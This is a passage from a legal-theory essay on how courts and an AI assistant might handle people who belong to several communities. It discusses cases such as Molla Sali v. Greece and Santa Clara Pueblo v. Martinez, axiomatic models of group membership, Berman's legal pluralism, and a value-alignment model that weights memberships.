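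Symeonides (2023) explains in *The Torts Chapter of the Third Conflicts Restatement* that when the parties share a domicile, the draft applies the law of that domicile to the allocation of losses, and that it has separate provisions for parties who do not. If someone's conduct in one state injures a person in another, the victim may ask for the law of the state of injury, provided that an injury there was objectively foreseeable. Where conduct and injury occur in the same state and one of the parties is domiciled there, American courts usually apply that state's law, according to Symeonides (2024) in *Plaintiff's Choice of Law in Cross-Border Tort Conflicts*. He also counted 105 cross-border cases, mostly between parties from different states with conflicting laws, and found that courts had chosen the law favouring the plaintiff in 90 of them (86%). So when the parties come from different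 states, courts and drafters look beyond domicile to where the conduct and injury occurred and what the laws provide.

The American Law Institute has not finished its *Restatement of the Law Third, Conflict of Laws*. Its members approved the torts chapter in 2023, with an amendment to the section that separates issues about conduct from issues about persons. The chapter may be cited as the Institute's position until an official text appears. On May 18, 2026, the members approved a sixth draft, which covers trusts, contracts, agency and business organisations, according to the Institute's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026). The Institute scheduled another meeting of the project's advisers for November 5.

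### Ranking a profession against a religion

These tests all compare things of the same kind. Frazer could count servants and household expenses in two houses, and the Claims Tribunal could compare years of residence in two countries. A similar measure is hard to find for a profession and a religion. A full-time nurse might spend forty hours a week at work and two at worship, so a test based on time would put nursing first for almost all nurses. A test based on how long she has belonged, or how hard it would be for her to leave, might put her faith first. There is no obvious reason to prefer one of these measures, and the result depends on which is chosen.

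Domicile offers little help because it has always attached people to places. In 1883 the English judge Joseph Chitty refused to recognise an "Anglo-Chinese" domicile for British residents in China because he knew of no authority for a domicile in a community that lacked sovereign power over the territory. The House of Lords abandoned this line of cases in 1918, but only so that Britons in such places could acquire a domicile in the foreign state itself. *Fractional Sovereignty* (Michalski, 2023) describes the traditional view behind such reasoning, that sovereignty is supreme power within a territory and cannot be shared. If two powers both claim to be supreme, a court has to choose between them. A church and a nursing council rarely claim supremacy over each other, and a nurse can follow both on most days.

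The alternative is to ask which membership is dominant for a particular issue. Weintraub argued for something close to this, using the case of Evan Jones, who left Wales in 1883 to escape a paternity suit and prospered in Iowa. In 1915 he sold his land and sailed for home, but drowned when the *Lusitania* sank. Iowa law gave everything to his daughter, who was born outside marriage, while British law gave it to his brothers and sisters. The Iowa court held that he had kept his Iowa domicile until he reached a new one, so the daughter inherited. But all the claimants lived in Britain, so Weintraub saw no reason for Iowa to have an interest in which of them got the money. He proposed asking which state had the paramount interest in distributing it.

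He suspected that judges were already defining domicile differently depending on the issue, without admitting it. In *White v. Tennant*, a West Virginia court held that a man had acquired a Pennsylvania domicile by unloading his furniture there, even though he then went back to West Virginia for the night. Law teachers like to ask whether the judges would have reached the same result if West Virginia had stood to lose a large inheritance tax.

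Judging dominance by issue makes more sense for communities that differ in kind. A nursing council has a plausible claim to govern what nurses do with medical information, however small a part nursing plays in their lives, but no particular claim to govern their marriages. This approach loses much of what made a single membership attractive, because one person may fall under different communities on different questions, and two communities can still disagree about where one issue ends and the next begins. And once a court asks whose rule has most to do with the issue, it is deciding mostly by the purpose of the rule, although membership was supposed to settle the question.

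The two versions have different consequences for the nurse whose patient's brother wants a prognosis. If the dominant membership depends on the person, the AI assistant has to work out whether she is a nurse first or a believer first, and the answer would determine whether the patient keeps control of his medical information. If it depends on the issue, her profession governs, because she knows the prognosis only through her work. The assistant would draft a reply telling the brother that she cannot discuss it without the patient's consent and offering to ask for it. It would set aside her faith's expectation that the family hears first. If it also had to know what the law lets a relative learn, it would apply the law of only one of her two countries, probably the one where she habitually lives. It would also set aside the forum's ban on medical advice, although she could easily answer without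 giving any.

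## The view that the person should choose

When a court cannot easily tell which of a person's memberships is dominant, it could ask her. On this view, someone who belongs to several communities may choose which of them governs her on a particular matter, and the court follows her choice as long as she really belongs to that community. European judges and lawmakers have accepted versions of this idea for wills, surnames and minority rights.

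### The case for asking

People know how they rank their own memberships, while outsiders mostly have to guess. The two courts that looked beyond Dorrance's declarations about his home reached opposite findings. If both states had accepted his word, his estate would have paid one inheritance tax instead of two. But he had tax reasons for what he said, and insincere choices are a serious problem for this view.

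Letting the person choose also suits communities that are not states. A state claims authority over everyone in its territory, whether or not they agree, but the authority of a church or a guild over an adult depends much more on her continuing to accept it. Her church therefore has less reason than a state to object if she would rather have another of her communities govern her will.

Letting the person choose also avoids Currie's worry about judges ranking policies. If she belongs to both communities, she can rank them herself, and the judge only has to record her choice.

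The timing of the choice matters a good deal. In the simple model where each party has an 80% chance of belonging to each community, if people choose after a dispute has begun, a plaintiff who belongs to both will name B, whose rule compensates plaintiffs, and a defendant who belongs to both will name A. True conflicts then stay at 64% of cases, as if nobody had chosen. If people choose before they know whether they will sue or be sued, and dual members split evenly, true conflicts fall to 23%, as they did with the coin toss. So the view works best when people choose early and in a form that others can check, such as a will.

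### A will in Thrace

Moustafa Molla Sali, a member of the Muslim minority of Thrace in north-eastern Greece, made a choice of this kind. In February 2003 he made a will before a notary under the Greek civil code, leaving everything to his wife, Chatitze. The estate included property in and near Komotini and in Istanbul. He died in March 2008, and a local court approved the will. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Molla Sali v. Greece* (2018) describes what happened next.

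In December 2009 his two sisters challenged the will and claimed three-quarters of the estate. They argued that because he had belonged to the Muslim community, Islamic law governed his estate and the mufti, a religious official appointed by the Greek state, had jurisdiction. Under that law close relatives inherit fixed shares, which a will can only supplement, and a widow gets a quarter if there are no children. They relied on treaties from the 1920s in which Greece had promised to let its Muslims settle family matters by their own customs.

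The sisters lost in the first two courts. The Rodopi Court of First Instance held in 2010 that the treaties aimed to strengthen the protection of Greek Muslims, so a court could not use them to take away a right that other Greeks had. The Thrace Court of Appeal agreed in 2011 that the husband had been free to choose which type of will to make. Greece's Court of Cassation reversed this in 2013, holding that Islamic inheritance law was part of Greek law, applied specifically to Greek Muslims, and did not recognise a will of this kind. The appeal court then had to rule for the sisters. The widow argued that the special regime covered only practising Muslims and that no court had examined whether her husband was one. In 2017 the Court of Cassation held that the strength of his religious feeling had no legal effect. Islamic law therefore applied despite his will, and the widow lost three-quarters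 of what he had left her.

Interest analysis would have been hard to apply here. The widow, her husband and his sisters all belonged to the Muslim community, and the husband and wife were also Greek citizens. The Islamic rule favoured the sisters and the civil code favoured the widow, so each community had a member to protect. Currie would have a Greek court break the tie by applying its own law, but that would not have settled the case because both sets of rules were Greek law.

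### A right to leave

All seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber ruled for the widow on December 19, 2018. They compared her with the widow of a non-Muslim who had made the same kind of will. That woman would have inherited everything, and the only difference was the husband's religion, so Greece had to justify treating the two differently. The government argued that it was protecting a minority and honouring its treaties. The judges answered that the treaties did not oblige Greece to apply Islamic law, and that Greek courts disagreed about whether applying it was compatible with equal treatment.

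They then said that a state doesn't have to give a religious community a special legal status, but if it does, it must apply the criteria without discrimination. A Muslim doesn't give up his right to equal treatment by making a civil will. The state also may not protect a minority's identity at the expense of members who choose not to belong to it or not to follow its practices.

The judges called this a right to free self-identification. They took it partly from the Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, which Greece has signed but not ratified. According to the explanatory report on that convention, nobody may arbitrarily choose to belong to a minority, because a claim to belong has to connect with objective facts about the person. But the judges described the choice not to be treated as a member as "completely free, provided it is informed",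 and held that both the state and the other members must respect it. They added that Greece had been the only country in Europe to apply Islamic law to some of its citizens against their wishes.

The government's best argument was that the sisters could reasonably expect their shares, because Greek judges had applied Islamic law to such estates since 1960. Giving more weight to the widow's expectations meant giving less to theirs. The husband had also never expressly renounced Islamic law. The widow could reply that the sisters had themselves accepted their parents' inheritance under civil law a few years earlier. The judges did not separately weigh what the sisters stood to lose.

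Nardocci (2019), in *Light on Article 14 between Discrimination by Association & Self-Identification Right*, objects that the judges avoided the harder conflict between a dissenting member and her group. The widow also belonged to the minority and had complained of discrimination in her own right. By treating her as someone who suffered because of her husband's religion, the judges could condemn the compulsory regime without deciding how far a community may govern its own members, or whether its unequal treatment of women was acceptable. Nardocci seems right, because the judges settled that the husband could leave the regime for the purposes of his will but said much less about what a member who stays may demand.

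Greece had already changed the law by then. Since January 15, 2018, the ordinary courts have decided family disputes in the minority under ordinary law unless the parties jointly ask a mufti to decide. The civil code governs inheritance unless the person making the will declares before a notary that Islamic law should apply. The reform came too late for Chatitze Molla Sali, whose case in the Greek courts was over. The judges welcomed it and said that going to a mufti now required the agreement of everyone concerned. For inheritance, however, the law requires only the declaration of the person making the will, so a husband in Thrace can still reduce his widow's share to a quarter without her agreement.

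### Choosing between nationalities

The European Union's inheritance rules give people a similar choice between nationalities. The law of the country where a person habitually lived at death normally governs the estate, but Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) No 650/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) lets people choose the law of their nationality instead. Someone with several nationalities may choose the law of any of them. Suppose a woman with Italian and Brazilian passports lives in Paris. French law will normally govern her estate if she does nothing, but she can choose Italian or Brazilian law. She cannot choose German law, because she is not a German national.

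When a person with several nationalities chooses which country's law will govern her estate, nobody has to decide which nationality better reflects her life. The guide *Which choice of law?* explains that her nationalities have equal status, so a court has no reason to prefer its own country's. Viarengo (2020) calls the power to choose a very important innovation, since people traditionally could not depart from the rules on succession. The person has to make the choice expressly, in a document that disposes of her property on death. The chosen law then governs the whole estate, so she cannot apply Italian law to her flat and Brazilian law to her savings.

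The EU's Court of Justice reached a comparable result on surnames in *Garcia Avello* (2003). A Spanish father and a Belgian mother had two children in Belgium with both nationalities. Belgian officials registered the children under their father's full surname, Garcia Avello. The parents wanted Garcia Weber, which follows the Spanish custom of taking one name from each parent. Belgium refused because it regarded the children simply as Belgians. The court held that Belgium could not treat them exactly like children who were only Belgian, since having different surnames in Belgium and Spain could cause them serious practical difficulties. The parents chose the name on the children's behalf, and the court did not ask which nationality was dominant.

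In both examples, people choose among memberships that a state has already granted and that anyone can check. Most faiths and online groups have no official body that issues proof of membership.

### Who decides whether a membership is real

If the forum accepts any claim to belong, people can choose the rules of communities that don't know them, but if it lets each community decide who belongs, the community can override the person. *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (Kasher and Rubinstein, 1997) studies the problem of deciding who belongs mathematically. Its examples include who counts as a Sikh, if Sikhs are to be the guardians of certain temples, and who counts as a Jew under Israel's Law of Return.

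In their model, everyone in a society names the people she considers to be Js, possibly including herself. A rule then turns all these opinions into a single list of Js. They proposed five conditions, or axioms, that such a rule might satisfy:

- Consensus: a person whom everyone counts in is in, and a person whom everyone counts out is out.
- Symmetry: if two people hold matching opinions and others regard them alike, the rule treats them alike.
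- Monotonicity: a member does not lose her place because somebody changes his mind in her favour, and a non-member does not gain one because somebody turns against her.
- Independence: whether a person is in depends only on opinions about her and on who else is in.
- The liberal principle: the list cannot be empty if somebody considers herself a J, and it cannot include everyone if somebody considers herself not to be one.

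They proved that the only rule satisfying all five axioms is that a J is anyone who considers herself a J. None of the axioms directly mentions a right to decide one's own membership, and the liberal principle concerns only the extreme cases in which the list of Js is empty or includes everyone.

The proof supposes that some rule leaves out Ruth, who considers herself a J. If everyone else says she is not a J, she stays out by monotonicity. The people the rule still admits are the insiders. Now suppose that Ruth and the insiders each name only themselves, and everyone else names nobody. Everyone else is out by consensus, since nobody named them. Ruth and the insiders are in matching positions, so by symmetry they are all in or all out. The liberal principle rules out an empty list, so they are all in. But opinions about Ruth and the list of other members are the same as in the previous case,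 so by independence she should be out. This contradiction means no such rule exists. A mirror-image argument covers people who consider themselves not to be Js.

*On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"* later showed that three of the five axioms are enough. Kasher and Rubinstein warned against reading the theorem as an argument for self-identification. The theorem is useful because anyone who rejects self-identification for a particular group can look for the axiom that fails there. For a nursing register, the liberal principle fails because there are no registered nurses if the council has registered nobody, even if some people think they are registered nurses. Kasher and Rubinstein thought fairness might require something like this principle for political groups but not for professional ones.

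They also reported that the result depends heavily on the axioms. Suppose everyone agrees that some people are Js and some are not, and the final list must reflect this. If the verdict on each person may depend only on opinions about her, the only rules that respect consensus let one person decide for everyone.

### Free to leave, but not to enter

In *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, Samet and Schmeidler (2003) described consent rules, which lie between self-identification and majority vote. Each rule has two thresholds, s and t. A person who says she belongs counts as a member if at least s people, including her, agree. A person who says she does not belong counts as a non-member if at least t people, including her, agree. The thresholds must satisfy s + t ≤ n + 2, where n is the number of people in the society.

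Take a society of ten people with s = 4 and t = 1. If Ruth says that she belongs and two others agree, she has three votes and stays out. With one more vote she is in. If she later says that she no longer belongs, she is out at once, even if the other nine insist that she is one of them. Other thresholds give quite different societies:

| s | t | What someone needs to get in | What someone needs to get out |
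|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Her own word | Her own word |
| 4 | 1 | The agreement of three others | Her own word |
| 10 | 1 | The agreement of all nine others | Her own word |
| 6 | 6 | The agreement of five others | The agreement of five others |
| 1 | 10 | Her own word | The agreement of all nine others |

The fourth row is a majority vote among the other nine, in which her own opinion doesn't count. The last row resembles the old regime in Thrace. According to the Greek government, the Court of Cassation would uphold a Muslim's civil will if everyone entitled to inherit under Islamic law accepted it, so he needed the consent of the people who stood to lose by it. The second row is closer to the European judges' view that a person may freely leave a group but not freely join one, although the test they had in mind for joining was objective facts about the person rather than the number of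 supporters.

The condition on s and t prevents the absurd result that someone whose claim to belong has failed could get in by denying that she belongs, as *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification* (2021) explains. A failed claimant has at most s − 1 supporters, including herself, so at least n − s + 1 people are against her. If she switches sides, at least n − s + 2 people say that she does not belong. This is certain to keep her out only if n − s + 2 is at least t, which gives s + t ≤ n + 2. With ten people, s = 8 and t = 6, the condition fails. Ruth could claim to belong and be out because she has seven votes, one fewer than she needs. If she then denied that she belongs, only four people would be against her, fewer than the six needed to exclude her, so she would be in.

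Whoever controls the electorate can manipulate these rules. Yang and Dimitrov (2016), in *How Hard Is It to Control a Group?*, studied when an organiser could get chosen people admitted by changing who votes. If s is at least 2 and t is 1, removing voters never helps, because it gives a rejected claimant no new supporters. Adding friendly voters can help, but it can be computationally hard to work out whether a limited number of them would be enough to admit a whole group of claimants. Neither tactic works under pure self-identification, because only the claimant's own vote matters.

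To apply a consent rule, we must also already know who the n people are. If they are the whole of society, outsiders help to decide who is a Muslim or a nurse. If they are only the existing members, someone must already have decided who those are. In a 1998 version of the paper, Samet and Schmeidler tried to avoid this circularity, using the example of hobbits. They required that the answer stay the same if non-hobbits change their minds about who the hobbits are. Combined with monotonicity, a strict form of independence and one further axiom, this requirement again leaves only self-identification, so a group's right to define itself becomes each individual's right to define herself. But the further axiom requires the result to be the same whether people vote on who is in or on who is out. This excludes any consent rule that makes entry harder than exit, so a community that wants to restrict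 entry would reject the axiom.

### A community's right to define its members

The best-known legal defence of that position is *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*. As Gillman and colleagues recount, Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, and lived on its reservation. In 1941 she married a Navajo man, and they brought up their children in the Pueblo. Two years before the marriage, the tribal council had excluded the children of women who married outside the tribe, though not the children of men who did. According to the encyclopedia entry *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, her seven children therefore could not vote or hold secular office in the tribe, stay on the reservation after her death, or inherit her house or her interest in the communal land.

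Martinez sued on behalf of all the women and children affected. According to the University of New Mexico, the trial court thought the Pueblo was best placed to balance equality against the tribe's self-government. An appeal court then ruled for Martinez, but in 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, with one dissent. It held that Congress had not authorised suits of this kind against tribes in federal court, but it did not hold that the rule was fair to women. In the Court's opinion, Justice Marshall wrote that such disputes often depend on tribal tradition and custom, which tribal bodies may be better placed to judge.

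The tribe had a practical stake in who joined, as well as its pride, because membership carried votes and rights in communal land. Each new member therefore affected what the others had. If anyone could join by saying so, a small community might lose control of its land and government to people with little connection to it. This is a strong reason to reject free entry, but a weaker reason to reject free exit, since a person who leaves makes no claim on what the others share. Even so, a small community may suffer if many people leave.

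The view that the person should choose can accommodate this by leaving the community to decide who belongs and letting each member decide whether the community's rule governs her affairs. But it does not help the Martinez children, who had lived as members all their lives and had no recognised membership to choose. A forum could partly help them by considering what the membership is for. For example, it might accept the council's decision on votes and land but still treat the children as members when interpreting a relative's bequest to "my people". Currie drew a similar distinction in his example of the couple who married in Italy.

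### Choices under pressure

A choice may also reflect what a person's family wants. The Greek government told the UN Human Rights Committee that members of the Muslim minority were "absolutely free" to go to the civil courts or to a mufti. This was untrue for many inheritances, as Molla Sali's widow found. A 2016 Council of Europe memorandum noted that muftis had conducted weddings by proxy without the express consent of the brides, some of whom were under age. The civil courts were supposed to check the muftis' decisions. Between 2007 and 2014 they enforced 866 (about 94%) and refused to enforce 51, and commentators thought most of the reviews were a formality.

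Nardocci refers here to the work of Susan Moller Okin and Ayelet Shachar on what group rights mean for women inside the group. A woman may know that she can go to a civil court, but also that her relatives will stop speaking to her if she does. Her choice would be informed, as the European judges required, but hardly free. After visiting Greece in 2008, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had the impression that many members of the minority did not want Islamic law to apply to them even as an option, and would have welcomed its abolition.

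Some rules protect people because lawmakers distrust the choices they would make under pressure, and the Massachusetts ban on wives' guarantees was probably one of them. If Sarah Pratt could have chosen Maine law in the guarantee itself, the ban would have given her very little protection, because any careful creditor would have asked her to choose it and her husband could have pressed her to agree.

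Defenders of choice reply that taking the choice away does not remove the pressure. Under the compulsory regime, a husband who wanted to leave everything to his widow needed the consent of the relatives who stood to lose by it, which gave the family more power over her. Defenders also argue that the default matters a great deal. Since 2018, a woman in Thrace who does nothing has the ordinary courts, and her husband cannot take a divorce to the mufti unless she joins the request. She may still give in, but she doesn't have to confront anyone to keep her civil rights. Formalities such as notarization also help, particularly if the notary sees her alone and explains what she would give up.

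For rules like the one in Massachusetts, the better reply is to concede the point. Where a rule exists to protect a weaker party from being talked out of her rights, a forum should not let her waive it by changing community. Identifying these rules takes judgment and can be condescending to the people they protect. Massachusetts itself abandoned its rule in 1874. But the concession leaves most of the view intact for wills, names and ceremonies, where people mainly decide about their own affairs.

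### The nurse's choice

This view seems simple at first in the case of the nurse whose patient's brother wants a prognosis. The AI assistant asks whether she wants to reply as a nurse or as a member of her faith, and drafts the message accordingly. It does not have to estimate which community matters more to her. It can take her word that she belongs to the faith, though whether she is a nurse depends on the nursing register.

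Suppose she puts her faith first and wants to tell the family. The rule on consent still protects the patient, who gave information to a nurse, or let her learn it, on the understanding that she would keep it to herself. She is free to leave nursing, but that would not entitle her to reveal what she learned as a nurse. She can waive her own protections but not his. For the same reason, she cannot remove his protection by choosing whichever of her two countries' laws gives relatives more access, or waive the forum's ban on medical advice, which protects its other users.

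The patient's choice, if anyone's, should decide whether the brother hears the prognosis. The patient may share her faith and want his family to know first, or he may not want his brother to know at all. The consent requirement already gives him that decision, so the assistant should draft much the same reply as it would if her profession's rules governed.

She can still decide whether to offer a prayer, whether to be present when the family hears the news, and whether to mention to the patient that some families like to be told first. But her choice cannot settle what she owes the brother, who belongs to none of her communities and has accepted none of their rules. She owes him at least an honest answer, so the reply should not imply that she doesn't know the prognosis.

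## The view that every membership should count

On the view that every membership should count, a court considers all of a person's communities, works out what each one requires, and satisfies as many of those requirements as it can. Of the four arrangements that Roccas and Brewer described, this is closest to merger, in which a person identifies with all her groups at once. If the court instead identifies her main membership or lets her name it, her other communities don't affect the decision, which matters if their rules protect somebody.

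Under this view, the forum has more to decide: which communities count, how much each counts, and what to do when it cannot satisfy them all. Supporters' answers range from a general attitude judges should adopt to a formula.

### What a state gains by applying another's law

Much of the legal debate starts from the work of Paul Schiff Berman, an American law professor who was writing about disputes on the internet. In *Towards a Cosmopolitan Vision of Conflict of Laws*, Berman (2005) begins by criticizing Currie, who held that a state's interest lay in having its own rule applied, usually for the benefit of its own people. Berman argues that a state gains very little when one of its citizens wins a lawsuit, and gains more from a system in which courts respect each other's laws, because its citizens and companies will need that respect elsewhere.

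Under Currie's fifth step, a court applies forum law whenever the forum has an interest. If Berman is right, the forum can have interests on both sides of the same case. The Oregon judges in *Lilienthal v. Kaufman* came close to recognizing this when they worried that Oregonians who avoid their debts would find fewer trading partners, but they still let Kaufman avoid his debts.

Berman also proposes that courts pay less attention to where things happened and more to the parties' affiliations with the communities that seek to impose norms on them. A person may have several such affiliations, with religious, ethnic or commercial communities as well as political ones.

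In one of Berman's cases, a French court asserted jurisdiction over Yahoo, an American company, because people in France could reach Nazi memorabilia through its auction sites, in breach of French law. Yahoo answered that the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protected it. The activity took place in both countries, so its location does not settle which law should apply. If French law applies, France is regulating an American website, and if it does not, American speech law in effect decides what French people can buy. Berman would ask how closely Yahoo had tied itself to customers in France, and he thought the ties were close enough to justify the French court's jurisdiction.

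### A Spanish city and an American registrar

Another of the three cases was about the web address barcelona.com. Joan Nogueras Cobo, a Spanish citizen, registered it in 1996 with a company in Virginia. He later formed a Delaware corporation, Bcom, which had no offices, employees or telephone listing in the United States. He and the servers stayed in Spain. In May 2000 the Barcelona city council, which owned many Spanish trademarks containing the word "Barcelona", demanded the address.

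Anyone who registers such an address agrees to a dispute procedure designed by ICANN, the private organisation that coordinates internet names. A panelist ruled for the city under that procedure in August 2000, and Bcom then sued in Virginia. The trial judge applied Spanish trademark law and ordered the company to hand over the address, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2003 (*Barcelona.com, Incorporated v. Excelentisimo Ayuntamiento de Barcelona*). Bcom had sued under a statute that lets the holder of an address show that its use is "not unlawful under this chapter", a reference to American trademark law. The appeals court also gave the panelist's ruling no deference.

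Berman thought this missed what the dispute was about. A Spaniard and a Spanish city were fighting over the city's name, and the only American connections were a registrar and a shell company. On his approach, a court would have looked at the parties' real ties instead of assuming that American trademark law should apply. This resembles the treatment of Nottebohm, whose new nationality also had little to do with his life.

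Berman's account of the ruling is incomplete, however. He attributes it to the registrar's location, which the judges mentioned, but they relied mainly on the wording of the statute. The city had also agreed that courts in Virginia could hear a challenge to the panelist's decision. A judge who shared Berman's attitude would still have needed a way around the statute, and close ties to Spain do not provide one.

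### Whether the other communities make a difference

In *Parochialism and pluralism in cyberspace regulation* (2005), a reply to Berman in the same symposium, Allan Stein separates two complaints that Berman had combined. He agrees with the first, that American courts apply their own law without noticing that they have a choice, and finds the argument about a state's long-term interest particularly strong. The second is that courts ignore the norms of communities that are not states. Stein objects that Berman's analysis of his own cases considers only the interests of states, so his pluralism is "doing no work". Berman also concluded that the courts had reached a defensible outcome in two of the three cases.

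The Barcelona case supports Stein. The registration agreement for the address included a norm from outside any state, the ICANN procedure. When Berman returned to the case in 2007, he relied on the parties' ties to Spain and did not mention the panelist's ruling, even though it favoured the same side. Affiliation matters more in his example of Indian emigrants who buy bonds from the Indian government partly out of attachment to the country. He suggests that Indian law should govern the purchase wherever they make it, but that is still the law of a state.

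Stein also doubted that courts could make sense of litigants whose rights depend on "multiple overlapping communities". He had argued earlier that internet users were not a coherent enough community to produce law. He seems right about internet users, but other groups are better defined. Sedler (2005), in *Law Beyond Borders*, describes an example Janet Koven Levit gave at another symposium that year. The Berne Union is an association of insurers that protect exporters against foreign buyers who fail to pay. Insurers from four countries founded it in 1934, and by 2005 it had 54 members and a detailed set of rules. A member that departs from a rule must notify the others, which may then depart from it to the same extent. The European Union and other official bodies have since adopted many of the rules. A court could identify the Berne Union's members and read its rules fairly easily. The same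 is true of a nursing council, but less so of a faith whose followers disagree about what it requires.

Ralf Michaels, whose argument Sedler also summarises, raised a different objection. He accepted that a state's interest in belonging to a community of states is a reason to apply another state's law, but denied that it is a reason to treat the norms of a church or a trade association as law. States have a shared interest in keeping lawmaking to themselves, and he compared them to a cartel. They can still use other communities' norms by writing them into their own law, consulting them when interpreting a contract, or delegating a matter to the group concerned. Michaels also warned that recognising such norms as law would multiply conflicts, because these communities disagree with each other as well as with the state. The number of pairs that can clash does grow quickly, from one for a person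 with two communities to ten for the nurse, who has five.

### Berman's later answer

Berman gave a fuller account two years later in *Global Legal Pluralism* (2007). In this account, a court should consider the laws of all the states affected, as well as treaties and emerging international norms. It should also consider the norms of other communities, such as industry standards, custom and the rules of particular activities, and traditional choice-of-law principles, for example that the result should not make it easy to evade regulation. The court may construct a hybrid rule that matches no single country's law instead of picking one of these.

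This makes the role of the other communities explicit, but it doesn't rank them. Berman concedes that his approach gives no "authoritative metric for determining which norms should prevail" and does not settle who should decide. He thinks nobody could supply such a metric, because any answer would be open to dispute. He offers something closer to a procedure, in which the court hears every community's claim, defers where it can, and explains why when it cannot. A community that refuses to let women or minorities take part may fall outside the arrangement. Berman expects the resulting compromises to satisfy nobody fully, but he hopes people who will never agree about norms may still tolerate those compromises.

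A duty to explain has some value because the losing community learns why it lost, and a bad reason is easier to challenge once a judge has written it down. But two judges could follow this procedure faithfully and reach opposite results, as the courts of Pennsylvania and New Jersey did in the Dorrance litigation even under much stricter rules.

### Dividing a dispute into issues

One way to make the view more definite is to decide each issue in a dispute under whichever law suits that issue, rather than applying a single law to the whole dispute. Lawyers call this dépeçage, French for roughly "carving up". A court might use one law to decide whether a couple were married and another to decide who gets the house. Weintraub's test of dominance by issue also takes one issue at a time, but on this view the purpose of dividing the dispute is to give each of a person's communities a part in the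 outcome.

The legal theorist Ayelet Shachar has worked out such a division between religious or cultural groups and the state. Shachar (2009), in *Sharing the pieces of jurisdictional authority*, argues that legal institutions should recognise the situation of people who are tied to several communities at once. The arrangement that she prefers, which she sets out in *Transformative accommodation* (2009), has three principles:

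- Sub-matters: the law divides each subject into parts. Family law, for example, has one part about status, such as who is married and who belongs to the group by descent, and another about property, support and the custody of children.
- No monopoly: neither the group nor the state controls every part, so each needs the other's cooperation to settle a whole dispute. A religious body might dissolve the marriage while a civil court divides the property.
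- Points of choice: at moments fixed in advance, a member can take a part of the dispute from one authority to the other, for instance if the first has given her no adequate remedy.

The points of choice are meant to change how both authorities behave. A religious court that treats wives badly has a reason to treat them better if they can take their claims elsewhere. A woman can use this pressure without leaving her community. If she could only choose between one complete set of rules and another, she might have to give up the parts she values.

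Under this scheme, the widow in Thrace would probably have inherited everything her husband left her in his will. A mufti could have determined whether the couple were married under Islamic law, and the civil code would have governed the estate. Neither spouse would have had to reject Islamic law on other matters.

The Martinez children are a harder case, because the Pueblo's decision about who was a member also determined who could stay on the reservation. If the tribe decides status and makes housing depend on it, the tribe effectively controls both. Dividing authority only helps if the civil authority can decide about housing without relying on the tribe's membership list.

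Dividing a case can also produce a result that no community intended. Suppose one community gives a widow the family home but no income, and another gives her an income but no home. If the court applies the second community's rule on homes and the first's rule on income, she gets neither. If it does the reverse, she gets both, and the other heirs lose more than they would under either law. Each community designed its two rules to work together. The court therefore has to compare the combined result with what each community would have given her, and adjust the result if it falls outside that range.

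Another objection is that the groups keep too much power. Cohen (2012), in *The politics and risks of the new legal pluralism in the domain of intimacy*, criticises transformative accommodation as status-based legal pluralism, in which the law that applies to someone depends on the group she belongs to. The religious authority already has its share of jurisdiction before she can choose, and Shachar relies on members being willing to go elsewhere, which family pressure can prevent.

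### A father's gift of shares

Michaels, who criticised Berman, later helped develop a different use of these methods. Knop, Michaels and Riles (2012), in *From Multiculturalism to Technique*, apply them to disputes in which equality for women seems to conflict with respect for a culture. They adapted their example from a settled Californian lawsuit in which Riles was an expert witness, and avoided using veils or forced marriages.

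Toru lives in Japan, where he founded a health food company. His daughter Yoshiko is a Japanese citizen who lives in California. He gives her all the shares in the company's Californian subsidiary, under a document that calls the transfer a gift in both English and Japanese. A year later she signs a proxy that lets him vote the shares for eleven months. They don't renew it, but he keeps making the important decisions for several years. Then the subsidiary loses a customer that accounted for three-quarters of its business. Yoshiko sells some land to raise cash. Toru wants a merger instead, and asks a Californian court to declare that he is still the real owner.

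Under Californian law he will probably lose, because a valid gift of shares carries the right to control them. He could have kept control through a trust or a voting agreement, but he used neither. His case is much stronger under Japanese law. Heads of family companies in Japan often transfer shares to a child "in name only", to show who should take over after they die, and Japanese courts have repeatedly accepted that the parent keeps control.

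Under the strict test, this would be a true conflict, since Japanese law favours the father, who is from Japan, and Californian law favours his daughter Yoshiko, who is from California. A Californian court following Currie would apply its own law, and Yoshiko would win. A judge who sees the case as a clash between Japanese tradition and women's equality may reach the same result, but only by treating the father's position as the Japanese one, although Yoshiko is Japanese too.

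Knop and colleagues want the judge to go through the technical steps first. The court asks whether it has jurisdiction and, separately, whose law to apply. It also decides whether the question is about, for example, gifts, companies or families, whether different laws can govern different issues, and whether the laws really conflict. Only at the end does it ask whether the foreign rule is so objectionable that public policy forbids applying it. Knop and colleagues argue that judges who follow this order often find an alternative before they have to decide how much cultural difference is too much.

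They propose no resolution of the case, but one can try their method on it. A court could use Japanese law to decide what Toru and Yoshiko owe each other, and Californian law to decide whom outsiders may treat as the owner, without either result undoing the other. Yoshiko's bank could then lend to the company relying on her signature, while she might still owe her father a duty to vote as he wished. Californian law already accepts something similar, since a voting agreement between shareholders binds only them.

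This division depends on the facts, though. If Toru wants to block the merger's rejection or the sale of land, someone has to control the company, and he and Yoshiko cannot both do so. Yoshiko could also fairly complain that a duty to obey her father is what she hoped to avoid. Careful technique narrows their disagreement and shows where it lies, but the court still has to decide who runs the company.

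### Memberships as weights

The view also has a mathematical version. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero model how people's values might change if everyone had a personal AI assistant. They represent a person's values as a point V in a space with several dimensions. Each group has a point E, representing the values that work best in its environment. In the main model, everyone belongs to only one group. The researchers admit that this does not fit overlapping identities and online communities.

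An appendix therefore replaces the single group with a list of weights. The weight cₖ, between 0 and 1, gives the degree to which a person is embedded in sub-culture k. Each sub-culture then pulls her values towards its own point:

rate of change of V = w × Σ cₖ(Eₖ − V)

Here w is the speed at which she learns, and Σ means adding up over all the sub-cultures. The same weights also affect how well she does, which the model calls her utility:

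U = exp(−β × [global distance² + Σ mₖ × (distance from Eₖ)²])

The global distance measures how far she is from the values of society as a whole, and β sets how severely the model penalises any departure. The weights mₖ are the original weights divided by their total, so they add up to 1. The penalty for local norms is a weighted sum of her squared distances from what each group expects.

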